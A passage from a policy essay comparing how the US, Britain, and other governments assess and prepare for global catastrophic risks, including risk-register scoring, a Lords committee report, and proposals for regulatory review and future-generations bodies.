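| Asteroids and comets | Steady or falling | Geological record and telescope observations | Deflection, still experimental |
| Climate change | Rising | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades | Many ways to cut emissions |
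| Nuclear war | Rising | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones | Lower tensions, fewer and smaller weapons |
| Pandemics | Rising | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for accidents and engineered viruses | Safer laboratories, less intrusion into animal habitats, vaccination |
| Supervolcanoes | Steady or falling | Clear that eruptions happen, unclear when and with what global effect | No credible method |

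Willis and colleagues conclude that global catastrophic risk has been rising overall and will probably keep rising, mostly because of human activity. The causes they list include rapid technological change and weak international cooperation.

The Act asks for experts' estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years. The study's main findings give no such figure, and a rough calculation shows why one would be of little use. The chance of a supereruption adds up to 0.2% over 30 years. The lowest estimates for nuclear war add almost nothing to that, but a chance of 80% this century, near the top of the range, comes to about 38% over 30 years if spread evenly:

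1 − 0.2^(30/100) ≈ 0.38.

Even without AI or pandemics, the combined figure could be anywhere from 0.2% to almost 40%, and not every nuclear war would be a global catastrophe. That range is so wide that a treasury could use it to justify almost any budget.

The study is more useful for comparing the evidence behind each hazard and the measures against it. But it lists no ways to improve response and recovery for AI, because nobody knows what form a catastrophe would take. That seems too pessimistic. Food reserves and continuity of government would help after many kinds of disaster, whatever their exact cause.

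The study's five recommendations are very general. They include more federal research, more international dialogue, and plans for dangers where the evidence is adequate, but none specifies an official, a sum of money or a date. The study also carries a notice that its results don't necessarily reflect the department's opinion, so a member of Congress who quotes it at a hearing may be told that the department never endorsed it.

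The Act has produced a competent study, published after the legal deadline. It is hard to point to any budget or decision that changed as a result. The next assessment is not due until 2033, and a ten-year interval is far too long for assessing risks from AI.

### How Britain scores its dangers

Britain's register is a more regular exercise. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of a classified national risk assessment. It covers 95 risks, including eight linked scenarios. Defence Online (2026) reported that seven are new, ranging from election interference to accidental damage to the gas network. None of the seven would be a global catastrophe.

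The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials score each risk. They first describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They score its impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) on the most severe of seven kinds of harm, which include harm to people, the economy and the environment. Then they score its likelihood from 1 to 5, using bands of below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. The percentages are the chance of the scenario happening within five years for accidents and natural hazards, and within two years for deliberate attacks, because such threats change faster.

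The table applies these bands to some of the yearly probabilities given earlier. Only the score for "disease X", the official name for a pandemic caused by an unknown germ, comes from the register.

| Event | Yearly chance | Chance within the period | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet-wide asteroid impact | 1 in 10 million | 0.00005% in five years | 1 |
| Volcanic supereruption | 1 in 15,000 | 0.03% in five years | 1 |
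| Catastrophe in the worked example, as an accident | 0.1% | 0.5% in five years | 2 |
| The same catastrophe, as an attack | 0.1% | Just under 0.2% in two years | 1 |
| AI catastrophe, on the expert panel's median | 0.07% | 0.35% in five years | 2 |
| Disease X | About 1% to 6% | 5–25% in five years | 4 |

The short assessment periods still allow global catastrophes to be included, but they put most of them in the lowest likelihood bands, where large differences in probability disappear. A supereruption is about 670 times as likely as a planet-wide asteroid impact, yet both score 1. A deliberate event can also score lower than a non-deliberate one with the same yearly probability, because officials count fewer years.

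The impact scale has a similar problem at the top. A serious failure of the drinking water supply and a pandemic that makes half the population ill both score 5, the maximum, so an event that ended civilisation could not score higher.

Suppose a flood has a 20% chance of happening within five years and would kill 50 people. It scores 4 for likelihood and, because of the damage it would do, 4 for impact. The catastrophe in the worked example has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and would kill 1% of the population, or about 690,000 people in Britain. It scores 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Organisations often multiply the two scores on such charts, which would rank the flood higher, by 16 to 10. But the expected deaths over five years are 10 for the flood and about 3,450 for the catastrophe.

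### What the register leaves out

The choice of scenario probably matters more than the scoring. If the distribution of harm has a fat tail, a large part of the expected loss comes from the extreme scenarios that officials exclude. According to an older account in evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the method generally required a danger to have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. A supereruption would meet that threshold, but a planet-wide asteroid impact would not. Neither appears in the 2026 guide's list of the most significant risks, although that list covers only some of the 95.

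The guide mentions a nuclear "miscalculation" that does not involve Britain or its allies. It also says the register leaves out some highly sensitive subjects, so the classified version may well cover a larger war.

Neither of the UK government's two risk assessments clearly covers a sudden loss of control of AI. The register covers sudden emergencies, while the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 dangers that develop over the medium to long term, including AI and climate change. In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, answered that the government kept all risks under review and already treated AI as a chronic risk, according to the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the government defines chronic risks as challenges that gradually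 erode the economy, security or way of life, and a loss of control could be sudden. Officials do have to record how AI worsens the emergencies on the register, such as cyberattacks, but that is a different danger from losing control of AI.

The government has a reasonable defence of these omissions. The UK Government's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for an earlier edition, explains that the assessment uses a representative set of risks, not a complete one, to plan for consequences that many dangers share, such as power cuts and large numbers of sick people. This works well if a global catastrophe is like a larger national emergency, but in some ways the two differ. Britain could buy food abroad after a national crop failure, whereas exporting countries might keep their food if an eruption darkened the sky everywhere.

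Covid-19 showed that a government can rank a risk highly and still be unprepared for it. The peer who opened a debate in the House of Lords (2023) recalled that British officials had ranked a pandemic among the highest-priority risks, and that a senior official had said other governments regarded Britain's assessment as a gold standard. But officials expected influenza, and thought a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths. By the time of the debate, Covid-19 had killed about 211,000 people in Britain, more than 2,000 times that number.

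The government has since changed its procedures. In a June 2025 reply to the Covid-19 inquiry, the UK Government (2025) described internal plans for each catastrophic risk, which set out what the Cabinet Office and the department in charge would each do. This is an improvement for risks that belong to no department, but only if officials have put them on the list.

### What the Lords committee found in November 2026

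The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?*, published on 16 November 2026, concluded that the British government "appears complacent" and that the country is underprepared. It found dozens of committees, strategies and plans with "resilience" in their titles, most of them unconnected to the others. Plans typically deal with one emergency at a time, such as a power cut or a cyberattack, and not with several that happen together or set one another off.

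In a very similar 2021 report, summarised in PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks*, an earlier Lords committee urged the government to build general preparedness instead of concentrating on forecasts of separate risks. Five years later, the new committee still found plans for separate emergencies, which suggests that governments can ignore a critical report as easily as a risk assessment.

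The 2026 committee was mainly concerned with hostile states, cyberattacks and supplies, but some of its evidence is relevant to global catastrophes. Britain's last antibiotics factory closed in 2025, and 80% of the active ingredient for its penicillin antibiotics comes from China. EconoTimes' *UK Lords Panel Urges Cross-Sector Tests for Emergency Plans* (2026) reported that witnesses said stocks of some foods and other goods would last only two or three days. A country in that position would struggle after any disaster that stopped world trade.

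Many of the recommendations concern who is responsible. The committee wants a cabinet minister who deals only with resilience, supported by a senior official, the Chief Resilience Officer. It also wants the prime minister to make an annual statement to Parliament, which a less senior minister now makes. The UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) also recommends larger reserves of food and medicine, and legal duties for businesses that provide essential services. The Cabinet Office would have six months to write a single national strategy, and the work would get multi-year funding.

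The committee wants both the register and the national exercises to test combinations of risks, according to *Are we ready?* (Williams, 2026), written for a consultancy that advises on such planning. The committee also asks the government to include emerging threats in its assessments and plans instead of treating them as hypothetical. For AI, this would be a change from the minister's answer in February.

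The Lords committee's recommendations do not bind the government, which normally has two months to reply. Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, noted that a cybersecurity bill the committee considers too weak had already taken more than five years to develop. The proposal that would be easiest to check is for the government to publish how well it meets the seven NATO standards for civil preparedness that Britain signed up to in 2016.

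### Criticism of national risk assessments in general

Britain's problems are common in other countries. In a 2023 article in the journal *Risk Analysis*, the New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson argued that national risk assessments omit almost all the largest dangers. They also used sample risks to show that the ranking of risks depends on the choice of time horizon, discount rate, scenario and decision rule. Governments rarely explain or justify these choices.

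Boyd and Wilson deliberately chose assumptions that make global catastrophes look less important. They discounted future harm substantially and ignored everyone not yet born, but the risks still looked far more important than their absence from the registers would suggest. They propose involving the public and outside experts in choosing the assumptions, with a public tool that shows how each choice affects the results. This could make a register a more honest account of the risks, but it would not give anyone a budget to reduce them. The surveys on extinction risk also suggest that the public would not necessarily put the largest dangers first.

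The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted a non-binding recommendation on governing critical risks in 2014 and reviewed progress in 2026. The notice in TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Tracking Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks* (2026) summarizes the message as a call for governments to anticipate crises rather than only react to them. If governments still need that advice after twelve years, the spread of risk assessments has evidently not stopped them from waiting for crises before they act.

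### Reviewing what agencies fail to do

The American system for reviewing regulations is another way to make officials consider catastrophes. A White House office called OIRA checks the cost-benefit analysis behind major new rules. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, points out that this happens only after an agency has proposed something. Suppose a laboratory safety rule would cost $1 billion and avoid $5 billion of expected harm. OIRA would examine those figures closely if the health department proposed the rule, but otherwise no one would have to calculate the $4 billion in expected net benefit that the country loses without it.

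Courts can strike down a badly reasoned rule, but they generally won't fault an agency for choosing less valuable work than it could have done. Outsiders can petition an agency to act and sue if it refuses. One such lawsuit led the Supreme Court to rule that the Environmental Protection Agency could regulate greenhouse gases. But this approach requires an existing law that covers the danger and somebody willing to pay for the lawsuit.

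Livermore proposes that OIRA lead a government-wide review of catastrophic risks, with at least one round of public comment. The office would look for regulations, new laws and research funding that pass a cost-benefit test. It would first work through the backlog of neglected risks and then update the review regularly.

This kind of review has partial precedents. Under George W. Bush, OIRA sent agencies "prompt letters" pointing out worthwhile measures they were not pursuing. Under Barack Obama, it told them to look for outdated rules, and many agencies found changes that saved substantial sums. So such reviews can change decisions, at least when the president supports them and the benefits are easy to measure. Estimating the savings from changing an old rule is much easier than estimating how far a laboratory rule would reduce the risk of an engineered pandemic.

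The proposed review has not been tried, so it has no results to judge. It would go further than the 2022 Act by comparing specific measures with their costs instead of only describing dangers. But it would rest on the president's authority, so the next president could end it. For example, in 2023 the White House lowered the discount rate that agencies use in cost-benefit analysis to 2%, which made distant benefits count for more, and in 2025 a new administration ordered a return to the older guidance. Livermore also warns that OIRA is short of money and staff and would need more of both.

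### Bodies that speak for future generations

Some countries have made a permanent body responsible for looking ahead. Wales passed a law in 2015 that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and it created a Future Generations Commissioner to monitor those bodies. The commissioner can review what a public body does and make recommendations. The body has to publish a response, but it can reject the advice if it gives a good reason.

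The best-known case is a plan for a motorway near Newport that would have cost well over £1 billion. The commissioner objected, and the Welsh first minister cancelled the road in 2019. But he cited the cost as well as the damage to the environment, so he might have cancelled it anyway. It was also an ordinary planning dispute, with a visible project and organised opponents. Wales has no control over nuclear weapons, and a dispute like this does not show whether a commissioner could get a government to address a danger nobody has seen.

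Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. Once per term, the government sends parliament a report on long-term issues, and the committee's 17 members of parliament write a reply. The committee has produced a great deal of work on technology and social change, but it doesn't usually handle bills or control spending. Finland is also unusually well prepared for emergencies, and the Lords committee wants Britain to copy its courses for senior leaders. The Committee for the Future doesn't deserve the credit for this preparedness, since Finland, with the Soviet Union next door, was building up emergency stocks decades before the committee existed.

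Unlike a report issued every ten years, a permanent body can keep returning to the same question until it gets an answer. But politicians who dislike its work can abolish it. Israel's parliament created the post of commissioner for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse after a single term.

### Whether a report can change incentives

The main objection to all these designs is that a report without money or a responsible official doesn't change anyone's incentives. In the earlier example of a prevention programme, a leader lost 0.2 percentage points of the vote by funding it and gained 0.04, a net loss of 0.16 points. A report confirming that the programme is worthwhile changes neither figure. To change the decision, it would have to make ignoring the danger lose the leader more than 0.16 points. A document that few voters have heard of will not do that, and Britain's register is aimed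 mainly at professionals who plan for emergencies.

Defenders reply, with some reason, that a report helps officials, legislators and voters hold leaders to account. A trusted public estimate could ease voters' suspicion that a leader who pays for prevention is corrupt or incompetent. It would also make it harder for a minister to claim after a disaster that nobody had given a warning. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee thinks the public would respond to frank information with trust rather than alarm, although this is more plausible for power cuts than for human extinction.

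The reply works best when a report contains something outsiders can check, such as the share of asteroids that NASA has found. The RAND study's recommendations are too vague for anyone to work out what percentage the government has carried out. A stronger law would set a deadline for the annex and name the official who must write it. It could also borrow the Welsh rule and require the White House budget office to publish either the amount it will request for each recommended measure or its reason for refusing.
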